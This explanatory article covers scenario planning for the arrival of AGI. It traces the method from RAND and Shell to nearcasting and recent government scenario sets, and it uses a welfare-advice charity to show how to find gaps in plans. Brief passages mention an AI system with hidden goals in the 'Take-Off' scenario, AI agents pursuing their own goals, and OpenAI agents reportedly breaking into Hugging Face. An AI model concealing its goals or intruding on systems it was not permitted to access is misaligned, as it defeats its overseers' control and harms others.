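# Scenario planning for transformative AI: using "if AGI arrived" questions to find gaps in plans

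## What an "if AGI arrived" question is and where the method comes from

An "if AGI arrived" question is a planning exercise in which a person or organisation supposes that very capable AI has suddenly arrived, asks what they would need and what they would wish they had already done, and compares the answers with their current plans. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that does most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. The exercise is a form of scenario planning, a family of techniques that American defence analysts worked on in the 1950s and that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought into business in the 1970s.

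Suppose the twelve staff of a small charity spend an hour on such a question: if a leading AI company announced AGI on Friday evening and outside experts confirmed it over the weekend, what would the charity do on Monday? They quickly suggest pausing the hiring round, finding out whether the new system can clear the casework backlog, and putting some money into reserve. Then someone asks who can move the money. The director thinks the finance manager can, but the finance manager thinks it takes a vote of the trustees, who next meet in March. Nobody in the room knows who may change the budget mid-year.

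The "if" part of the question is the *condition*: what has arrived, when, who has it and what else has stayed the same. In the charity's case, one company has had AGI since Friday, and the charity's staff, money and obligations are unchanged. A *scenario* is the future that the staff build on that condition and treat as true for planning, without claiming it is likely. A *planning gap* is something the scenario would require that present plans do not provide. The charity lacks a decision rule, while another organisation might lack a skill, a cash reserve or a contact. The charity would also have needed that rule after a flood or the loss of a large grant, so the gap is worth knowing about even if AGI never comes.

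### Scenarios, forecasts and contingency plans

A *forecast* is a statement of how probable an event is, or when it is expected. "There is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2030" is a forecast, and someone who makes many such statements builds a track record. The charity's scenario doesn't create a track record because the staff predicted nothing. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes scenarios as "not projections, predictions, or preferences".

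The best-known case against planning from forecasts alone comes from Pierre Wack, an economist who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) conceded that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, but he thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow's world will be much like today's. Their forecasts hold up for years and managers come to trust them, but they fail when a big shift comes, which is when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters had the economy growing by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

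A *contingency plan* sets out what to do if a named event occurs. Its writers first need some idea of what the event would require, and a scenario can give them one. The charity's contingency plan might be a single sentence saying that in an emergency the director and the treasurer may together move up to a tenth of the annual budget, and must tell the trustees within a week. If the staff hadn't spent an hour working through the scenario, they probably wouldn't have known they needed this rule.

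### Why people who disagree can still answer

Staff can answer an "if AGI arrived" question without agreeing on how likely AGI is, because the question is about what would follow from its arrival. If one staff member puts the chance of AGI within five years at 2 per cent and another puts it at 60 per cent, both can still see that the budget rule is missing.

This matters because arguments about the odds are hard to settle. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, cites a forecasting tournament on existential risks, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2023. Subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) debated for months, but their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI did not converge, and the experts' stayed much higher. A charity's staff are unlikely to do better in an afternoon, and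 waiting for agreement about dates could delay their preparations for a long time.

"What if" and "how likely" can't be fully separated. People who think AGI is improbable often picture something different from people who expect it soon, so they may also disagree about what it would require. Writing out the condition in detail removes much of this problem. Probability also matters when closing a gap is expensive. The budget rule takes an hour of the trustees' time and is worth having at almost any odds, but whether to hold a year's running costs in cash depends on how likely AGI is.

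### What exactly has arrived

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the answers to these questions. The economist Anton Korinek defines AGI demandingly, as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer a scale of levels, which Convergence Analysis sets out in a companion piece to its research agenda. A "competent" system outperforms at least 50 per cent of skilled adults, an "expert" system 90 per cent, a "virtuoso" system 99 per cent, and a "superhuman" system everyone. The DeepMind team thinks that the competent level best fits many older ideas of AGI and could already bring rapid social change. Surveys often ask instead when AI will match people at some share of tasks, usually between 80 and 100 per cent.

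If AI outperforms half of a law firm's lawyers, the partners have to think about supervision, retraining and fees, but if it outperforms all of them, the partners have to ask why clients would still hire the firm. Two partners who use "AGI" to mean different levels of AI capability will list different gaps, and may mistake this for a disagreement about the firm.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches humans at everything. Convergence Analysis similarly defines it as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Its examples don't require a high level of general intelligence. Narrow AI might transform how energy is produced and end scarcity, or a malicious group might use AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone.

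AGI could also arrive before the transformation. After a company develops such a system, people still have to build applications, adopt them and change how they work before society changes. Convergence Analysis thinks this interval could be short, because adoption of new technology has been speeding up and AI agents with their own goals might not wait for people to adopt them. Still, on the charity's imagined Monday, most of the world looks as it did on Thursday. The gaps in the charity's plans that day concern authority and information, but three years later they might concern whether its donors still have wages.

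### From nuclear war to oil

The word "scenario" entered planning largely through Herman Kahn, an analyst of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the idea to a distinction that Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann drew in 1957. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation, and analysts can handle it by calculation. That approach fails for "real" uncertainty, which arises when people start from different assumptions and objectives. To deal with real uncertainty, Kahn wrote plausible stories. Each was meant to show how a hypothetical situation might come about, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Planners who ask an "if AGI arrived" question assume the arrival, so they can skip most of the first task and concentrate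 on what people can do.

Scenario planning also had origins outside RAND. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) lists the French government and the US military among its users in the 1950s. Kahn was the method's main promoter. He left RAND in 1961 and set up the Hudson Institute, which by 1964 was charging companies between $5,000 and $25,000 to join a programme on the future. Shell was an early client.

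Shell had been planning with a system that forecast six years ahead and largely assumed growth. In 1971 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland instead gave top management four scenarios, including a surprise-free future, one in which oil-producing governments tripled the tax they took, and one with slow economic growth. The managers found the numbers reasonable but could do nothing with them, and Wack summed up the usual reaction to such scenarios as "So what!"

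The September 1972 scenarios were cleverer. In one family, oil supplies broke down in 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation. The other family assumed that enough oil would be available and spelled out what this would take. The planners called one of these futures the "three miracles". Explorers would have to make large finds in all the oil provinces at once, though Shell's own staff gave each province only about a 30 per cent chance. Producing countries would have to pump whatever consumers wanted and leave the proceeds in the bank while inflation eroded them. There could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would remain to meet it. Shell's managers had been relying on all of this without writing it down. This is the part of the Shell story closest to a search for planning gaps.

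The crisis came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios. Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled.

### How much the scenarios helped Shell

The company's anniversary book, Shell (2013), calls the episode "Shell's 1973 oil shock scenario success". Michael Jefferson, who joined as chief economist in January 1974, later reviewed the scenario books. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) reports that the highest case in the January 1973 book had oil rising only to $6.15 a barrel. His own guess, given to Shell's chairman some time before, had been $10 to $12. The scenarios also pointed Shell towards nuclear power. It bought half of a reactor business in 1973, at great cost, and sold out in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jefferson still calls the ability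 to think in alternative futures "a huge advantage" to Shell, but he considers the wider record of scenarios mixed.

Historians have been more skeptical of the legend. Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios improved Shell's strategy or finances, and argues that former Shell planners, a ghostwriter and a business publisher built up Wack's reputation years afterwards. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, likewise describes exaggeration and myth-making in the management literature. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, welcomes this skepticism but thinks it goes too far, because Wack's papers show that his work influenced Shell, and British government archives suggest that the scenario method shaped the Heath government's response to the energy crisis.

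Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", so it should be judged by whether people changed their plans. Wack had every reason to report that most did, but he wrote that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He redesigned the 1973 scenarios around managers' own concerns and believed that these worked much better, though he added that the embargo soon convinced anyone who still doubted. We can't know how Shell would have done without scenarios.

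The difficulty has persisted since the 1970s. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios at 24 major Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the work as a formality, and most disclosed little about how the scenarios had informed their strategy.

### The transfer to AI

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, brought the approach to economic policy. Because leading researchers disagreed sharply about the pace of AI, he thought it unwise to plan for one future and proposed three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years, and AGI in five years. He gave each more than a 10 per cent chance. He argued that governments should test their taxes, safety nets and financial rules against all three, and watch indicators such as AI benchmarks, investment and adoption to see which scenario is closest to what is happening.

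The economic model that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh shows how a scenario exposes a gap in a plan. Wages rise at first in every scenario. In the two AGI scenarios, output then grows much faster and wages collapse as the economy nears AGI, because machines replace scarce labour. A treasury that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a planning gap in both, and its officials can find it without deciding whether AGI will arrive in five years or 20.

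In 2024 Convergence Analysis argued more broadly for using scenario planning across AI safety and governance. It divides the work into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them, and sees this as a complement to forecasting. It focuses on transformative AI arriving within about ten years, because that would leave society the least time to adapt. It also warns that its own research could attract investment in dangerous AI by describing powerful AI vividly.

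Both proposals compare several futures, while an "if AGI arrived" question usually considers only one. Korinek warns against planning for a single scenario, and a charity that reorganised itself around the one it had imagined would be making that mistake. It is safer to use the scenario to search for gaps than to base the whole plan on it. Planners can also repeat the search under different conditions, such as a slower arrival or a different owner.

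Planners first write down the condition, often by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, an approach known as nearcasting. They then reason back from the scenario to what they would need, and list what their present plans lack. An organisation will usually want to put the question to a group, whose members decide what to do as the scenario unfolds, as in RAND's Day After exercises. The planners then choose which gaps to close, weighing cost, preparation time and the odds of the scenario. Finally, they assign each chosen gap to a named person with a deadline, and somebody checks that the person has closed it.

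## Deciding what the scenario assumes

"AGI arrives next year" is too vague to plan with. A charity's director may picture a cheap assistant that clears the casework backlog, while the treasurer pictures donors losing their jobs. Planners have to specify what the AI can do, what it costs, when it arrives, who controls it, who knows about it and what stays the same.

Suppose the charity advises people on welfare benefits. Its staff might rewrite the condition like this:

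> On Friday 29 January 2027 an American company puts an AI agent on general sale. The agent can take a benefits case from the client's first letter to a finished appeal, and a senior caseworker would send nine out of ten of its appeals unchanged. Each case costs £2. Outside testers confirm the results over the weekend and every newspaper reports them. The charity's staff, money, contracts and legal duties are the same as on Thursday, and the government has not responded.

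The staff made these numbers up, and nobody has to believe them. Their purpose is to get twelve people to answer the same question.

### What each choice changes

A scenario that assumes an AI can do a task also needs to state how reliably it can do it. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if a success rate of 50 per cent is enough. If the user needs 80 per cent, the figure drops to 70 minutes. A charity whose agent botches half its appeals mostly has to work out how to check them, but if the agent botches only a tenth, the charity can think about clearing its backlog. An AI's judgement may also lag behind its skill. The same article describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without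 question and lost $62,000 in four months.

Cost is best stated per finished task. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman argues that buyers should ignore this price, because an expensive model that gets a job right first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries. The charity could help everyone on its waiting list at £2 a case, but at £200 it would have to choose between clients, and it may have no rule for choosing.

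The assumed date determines which preparations count. Eight weeks is too short to recruit anyone, so a group that assumes an early date finds out what it could do with the people and money it already has. RAND's games use a horizon of 12 to 18 months, which leaves time for some preparation. The date is a supposition like everything else in the condition, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't affect it at this stage.

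Who controls the AI matters because few powerful systems reach everyone at once. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying customers within days, but kept its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Delays could be much longer. In the most extreme of the British government's scenarios, the American government gets the best systems first, a few close allies get them several months later, and the public gets them several months after that. If the office that decides benefit claims had the agent six months before the charity did, its caseworkers would be arguing against a much better equipped opponent.

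The group also has to decide who knows that AGI has arrived. A developer might have it for months and tell nobody, and then the charity would have nothing to react to. Assuming secrecy is more useful for a regulator or an intelligence agency, whose plans might include no way of finding out.

Finally, planners should leave their own response out of the scenario. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the source of the official British scenarios, leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their policies against them. The charity should do the same. If the condition says that the trustees have already set up an AI committee, participants won't notice that the charity doesn't have one.

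### Capability, deployment and transformation

"Arrival" can refer to events that are years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), divides it into three stages, and the charity would find different gaps in its plans at each.

*Capability existence* is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The charity can't buy the system yet, but may already be exposed to its risks. If criminals got hold of an AI that is very good at finding software flaws, they could put the charity's confidential records of clients' illnesses and debts at risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying safety and security measures to capability because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it.

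*Operational deployment* is the stage at which people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working, but society as a whole has not yet changed much. The charity's rewritten condition is set at this stage. The charity needs someone with authority to buy the agent and someone to check its appeals, and the trustees need to know who is liable when an appeal is wrong.

*Societal transformation onset* is the point at which AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. In the British government's "Transformation Economy" scenario, only half the workers AI replaces find new jobs, while income tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises. The charity would have far more clients, and the public bodies that fund it would have less money. Buying the agent wouldn't close that gap. The charity might need other sources of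 income, which take years to develop.

The stages could be decades apart or close together. After American factories began adopting electricity, industry-wide productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might help speed up its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the gaps will be as long as they were in the past.

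People who have different stages in mind can seem to disagree when they don't. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This suggests a group should agree on the stage before it debates what to do.

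### Nearcasting

The charity's condition, very capable AI in a world otherwise like today's, is an example of *nearcasting*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took the name from "nowcasting", such as using polls to estimate who would win an election if people voted today.

Karnofsky wanted to know which grants would help, but many actions looked helpful under one theory of how AI would develop and harmful under another. He thought it would be easier to judge them in a specific situation than in an unspecified decade. His nearcast concerns an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can take an extra 6 to 24 months for safety work without a rival overtaking it with less safe AI. AI methods and the wider economy have changed only modestly. These assumptions let him ask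 what Magma should do with the extra time.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for working this way. Once planners know what they would do in a familiar world, they can ask how the real future is likely to differ and adjust. Thinking ahead is especially valuable if transformative AI comes soon, because people will have little time to react. That is also the case a nearcast describes best, since the world will probably still resemble today's. Planners can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their answers change. Karnofsky doesn't consider this a good feedback loop, but he thinks it is better than most of what the field has.

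Karnofsky also acknowledges that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of the knowledge we trust comes from observation and experiment. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards, though he thinks the evidence that people can't reason about the future is weaker than critics suppose. Another weakness is the assumption that transformative AI is a year away in a world that has barely changed. This would require an extremely fast transition, and he expects the real one to be somewhat slower.

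He thinks the skill is to tell broad themes from details too specific to bet on. We can predict that the climate will warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day. In the charity's condition, cheap and competent casework is a theme that could appear in many futures. The £2 price is a detail, so a plan that works at £2 but fails at £5 is a poor one.

One critic thought the name "nearcasting" gave the practice undeserved credibility because it sounds like "nowcasting". People who nowcast elections or the weather soon find out whether they were right and build a track record over time, but nearcasters get no such check. The critic proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection is fair, but it only affects planners who treat a nearcast as a kind of forecast.

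### If AI arrives gradually

A more serious objection is that there will be no arrival to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them. In safety-critical and other consequential fields, they expect adoption to run decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators adapt slowly. If they are right, the charity will face years of small purchases, revised guidance and complaints, and staff who rehearse for a sudden arrival will have practised for the wrong thing.

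The pair returned to the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after some readers took the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as support for it. They argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they offer this view as an alternative to a worldview centred on superintelligence. They explain that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The debate was still going in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treated it as the fundamental question about AI in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

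The evidence so far fits a scenario in which AI capabilities advance quickly but transformation is slower and less even. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. According to the Government Office for Science, that length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Effects on employment have been much less uniform. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely than others to add staff, but also a finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 per cent below expectations. Anyone who used only one of these trends to measure the arrival of AGI would badly misjudge the other.

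It can be worth assuming a sudden arrival even if a gradual one is more likely, because it leaves people the least time to improvise. The charity could notice and deal with most gaps one at a time if its casework changed over fifteen years, but if the change happened over a weekend, it would have to rely on what it had already prepared.

This defence doesn't cover harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the charity gives the agent its easy cases, saves money by not replacing trainees, and discovers in 2035 that nobody on the staff knows enough to check an appeal. No single decision led to this, and a group that works only on the weekend scenario will miss the problem. The group can find it by running a slow variant, in which the agent improves by a few percentage points a year and the charity's main funder trims the grant each time. The staff then have to say at what point they would act and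 who would notice when they reached it.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a different problem with assuming a familiar world. AI could transform the world in many ways, and the early transformations change the conditions for later ones, so the paper considers which will come first. It describes three illustrative paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very rapidly, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI speeds up growth and research across many sectors and puts many people out of work before an intelligence explosion begins. In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it can do very large tasks independently.

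Nearcasting comes close to assuming the silent path. Forethought worries that this path gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed. Karnofsky sees that ease as an advantage. It probably makes a nearcast a good starting point, but not enough on its own. Forethought also doubts that the silent path is the most likely one, because today's systems already seem close to powering large changes and technology rarely advances in big jumps. It accepts, though, that someone could reasonably concentrate on that path.

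The other paths would give the charity different work. After some years of a turbocharged economy, a new government might have rewritten the whole benefits system before AGI arrived. On the epistemics-first path, clients would come in with advice from their own AI, officials would rely on a different one, and the charity's most useful service might be to explain which was right. The staff will miss both possibilities if they assume that only the agent changes.

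### How many scenarios to use

The Government Office for Science drew on more than 70 experts to build its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It picked five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The team tested the outcomes against one another and threw out implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

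The 2026 edition also has five scenarios, but it uses six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, the loss of jobs, and international cooperation. The "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little freedom and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

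In two more scenarios, AI is more capable and matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth", people still supervise most work and many new jobs appear, while in "Transformation Economy" unemployment reaches recession levels. Only "Take-Off" assumes AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything, and its leading system has hidden goals. If the planners had varied only capability, they would have had three futures and missed much of what a government department needs to prepare for.

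The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another, framing each as a yes-or-no question. It defined them tightly enough that an observer could often tell whether each had happened. A "clear front-runner", for example, is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. CFG dropped those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest, aiming for no more than about ten groups to avoid overwhelming readers.

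CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates. In Plateau, good training data runs short in 2026 and investors lose interest. A leading company then makes a final, enormous attempt to train a better model. In one ending, the model disappoints and AI stocks crash, but cheap, useful tools keep spreading. In the other, the attempt succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers use versions without its safeguards to attack businesses and local governments.

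Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are, and readers shouldn't infer it from the mix. CFG left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policymakers, and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The share of its scenarios that end badly is therefore weak evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

Building the CFG set took eight months, which a charity can't spare. A small organisation can start with one condition and change one choice at a time. The staff might first suppose that anyone can buy the £2 agent, then that only the benefits office has it, and then that it improves slowly over ten years. The missing budget rule will probably appear in all three. If a gap appears in only one, the staff can see which assumption it depends on. They can stop when another variant produces no new gaps.

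### How extreme a condition can be

Scenarios should be uncomfortable. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even when they think it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues report that planning for harder cases often produces responses that also work in easier ones. They base this on experience in national security and don't test it, but the charity's budget rule fits the pattern.

A scenario is useful for planning only if something the planners do beforehand could make a difference. A charity that fights poverty won't find gaps in its plans by imagining that AI has killed everyone, or that AI has already ended poverty. A quick test is to ask the group for one thing they would do in the scenario that depends on a preparation they could make now. If nobody can think of one, the scenario is too extreme for that group, though it may still suit another. For example, a charity can do little about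 an AI that hides its goals, but a government that decides which systems may run the power grid can do a great deal.

A condition that seems impossible to plan for often becomes usable if the scenario covers a shorter period. Take-Off may end in catastrophe, and the Government Office for Science says its outlook to 2040 is much more uncertain than its picture of 2030. But the 2030 picture still includes employers, prices, ministries and protests, so people can plan for it. The charity could likewise ask about the first month after the agent goes on sale rather than the following decade.

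### When people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

By late 2026, asking what would happen "if AGI arrived" had become awkward because some prominent people thought it already had. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

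The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Huxiu counts four incompatible definitions in use. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic by how much AI accelerates research. A model can do very well by one of these definitions and poorly by another.

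AI progress continued while people argued about the meaning of "AGI". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, as one of several results from ten days in November. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. A mathematics department that waited for agreement about AGI before reviewing its PhD programme would have waited too long. The educator Stefan Bauschard argues similarly about schools in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). He doubts that Astra is AGI, but thinks AI can undermine the assumptions behind schooling without meeting every definition.

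OpenAI and Microsoft had already tried to make a large decision depend on the label "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempt from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that didn't specify who would judge or by what measure.

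OpenAI and Microsoft repeatedly changed their test for AGI. Their 2023 agreement, reported by the news site The Information in 2024, defined AGI as the point where OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was measurable but had little to do with intelligence. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would also last until the panel verified AGI.

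In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped relying on a test for AGI. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement gives predictability as a reason and doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman confirmed this at the Astra launch, saying that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before the April amendment, a formal declaration of AGI could have started a dispute over a great deal of money.

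If two companies with that much at stake couldn't settle on a workable test, a charity shouldn't build its plans on one. It can plan around observable developments instead. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for governments: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research.

Even observable measures need careful wording. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can explore unfamiliar environments and work out their rules. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. If a scenario's condition were "AI passes ARC-AGI-3", planners would argue about whether it had been met.

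Planners can avoid most of this by describing how well the AI does their own work. The charity's condition is that a senior caseworker would send nine out of ten of the AI's appeals unchanged. The staff can test this by removing the names from twenty closed cases, giving the cases to the best agent on sale and having the caseworker mark the results. If at least eighteen pass, the AI in the scenario probably already exists for the charity's purposes, and the staff should deal with the gaps in their plans now.

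## Working back from the scenario to the gaps

In the charity's scenario, the £2 agent goes on general sale on Friday 29 January 2027. To find the gaps in their plans, the staff decide what they would do first, work out what each action needs, and check whether they have it.

### The procedure

1. Everyone reads the condition and writes alone for about fifteen minutes.
2. Each person lists the first things the charity should do in the scenario, in order. Every item is something a particular person does, so "the director emails everyone on the waiting list" counts and "communications" doesn't.
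3. Beside each action, the person notes what it needs in the way of authority, money, people, information and relationships.
4. The person marks every need that the charity couldn't meet today.
5. The group compares lists and records each missing item as a gap, with the reason it matters.

People write alone because they often keep their doubts to themselves in meetings. The psychologist Gary Klein demonstrated this at a 2022 workshop that McDermott (2023) attended. He gave participants time to review the agenda, then asked for questions or comments on the plan, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but didn't mention them, not realising that Klein's question was part of the lesson. If people at a conference on decision-making won't question the agenda, a junior caseworker probably won't tell the director that a plan breaks the law.

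Writing alone may also produce more ideas. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which people brainstorming in groups came up with fewer unique ideas than people working alone.

Suppose the casework manager starts by giving the agent all 300 cases in the backlog. That costs £600, which the manager can already spend, and the case files are in the database. But if the charity's only senior caseworker takes half an hour to check each appeal, checking them all will take 150 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Clients have agreed to let staff and volunteers see their medical records, but nobody knows whether that consent covers an AI company. The charity's insurer would also have to confirm that it covers mistakes in appeals written by AI, and nobody knows whom to call.

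In the fourth step, something should count as existing only if somebody can produce it, such as a signed rule, a bank balance or a phone number. If the answer is "We could sort that out", it should count as missing.

### The gap record

A record for the shortage of checkers might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | Only one person can check the agent's appeals |
| Scenario | £2 agent on general sale from 29 January 2027 |
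| Action it blocks | Giving the agent the 300-case backlog |
| Kind of need | People |
| What exists today | One senior caseworker; two juniors who have never signed off an appeal |
| Why it matters | About 30 of the 300 appeals will need changes. Without a check, those clients could lose money they are owed |
| Other variants | Appears if the agent improves slowly; doesn't appear if only the benefits office has it |
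| Lead time (from decision to readiness) | About six months to train a junior |
| Useful without AGI? | Yes, if the senior caseworker falls ill |

The entry for the gap should describe what is missing and leave the solution open. "We need an AI policy" is a poor entry because the charity could write a policy and still have only one person who can check an appeal. The entry should also explain why the gap matters, because six months later the staff will have forgotten the discussion, and an entry that just says "more checkers" will look like a request for a bigger budget.

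Several people's actions often depend on the same missing item. If the director wants to pause hiring, the manager wants to buy the agent and the treasurer wants to build a reserve, all three need someone with the power to change the budget. The group should write one record that lists all three actions.

### What people would wish they had done

Some needs can't be met on Monday, however much the charity spends. The charity may need permission from 300 clients before it can share their records, and many of them will take weeks to answer a letter. If it had added a line about AI to its client form in 2026, it would already have most of the answers. So once the staff have a list of gaps, they should ask what they would wish they had done before AGI arrived. This is a form of *backcasting*, which means reasoning back from a supposed future to what should be done now. RAND also uses backcasting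 in its games.

Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in the United States, recommends this question in a memo he wrote for an event in early 2026. He published it in July, after people told him that planning inspired by it had helped them respond to a real incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Many people in AI policy expect a crisis to make governments suddenly willing to act. Kasten compares this to February 2020, just before the pandemic took over politics. He argues that in such a moment, policymakers have no time to think and must use what they already know. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve, drew on his academic work on financial panics. In 2020 Anthony Fauci drew on 30 years of experience and contacts from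 fighting epidemics.

On his regular trips to the San Francisco Bay Area, Kasten met many people who seemed to expect AI to transform the world within two or three years. When he asked what they would do once the crisis came, they had no specific answer. Typically they supposed they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. Kasten admitted he hadn't finished a plan for his own job either.

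Kasten wants every AI organisation to have a *runbook*, a written list of first actions for a named event, with a person responsible for each. It should cover the one to three crises that the organisation thinks most likely to make AI the top issue in American life, and the organisation should update it twice a year. Staff then work backwards from the runbook to find gaps in their current efforts by asking, "What do I really wish I had done by then?" Kasten's example works best if the organisation has already worked out its policy proposals and got to know the important officials, their staffers and their staffers' staffers.

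Kasten expects most organisations to guess the crisis wrong, but he thinks an imperfect plan is better than none. One reader imagined that within a year someone would release a free model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and that amateur hackers would do enough damage with it to cause a recession. Politicians would then try to ban open models, treating AI as a security problem and paying less attention to the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended. An organisation whose runbook covered only unintended goals would have little to offer in that crisis.

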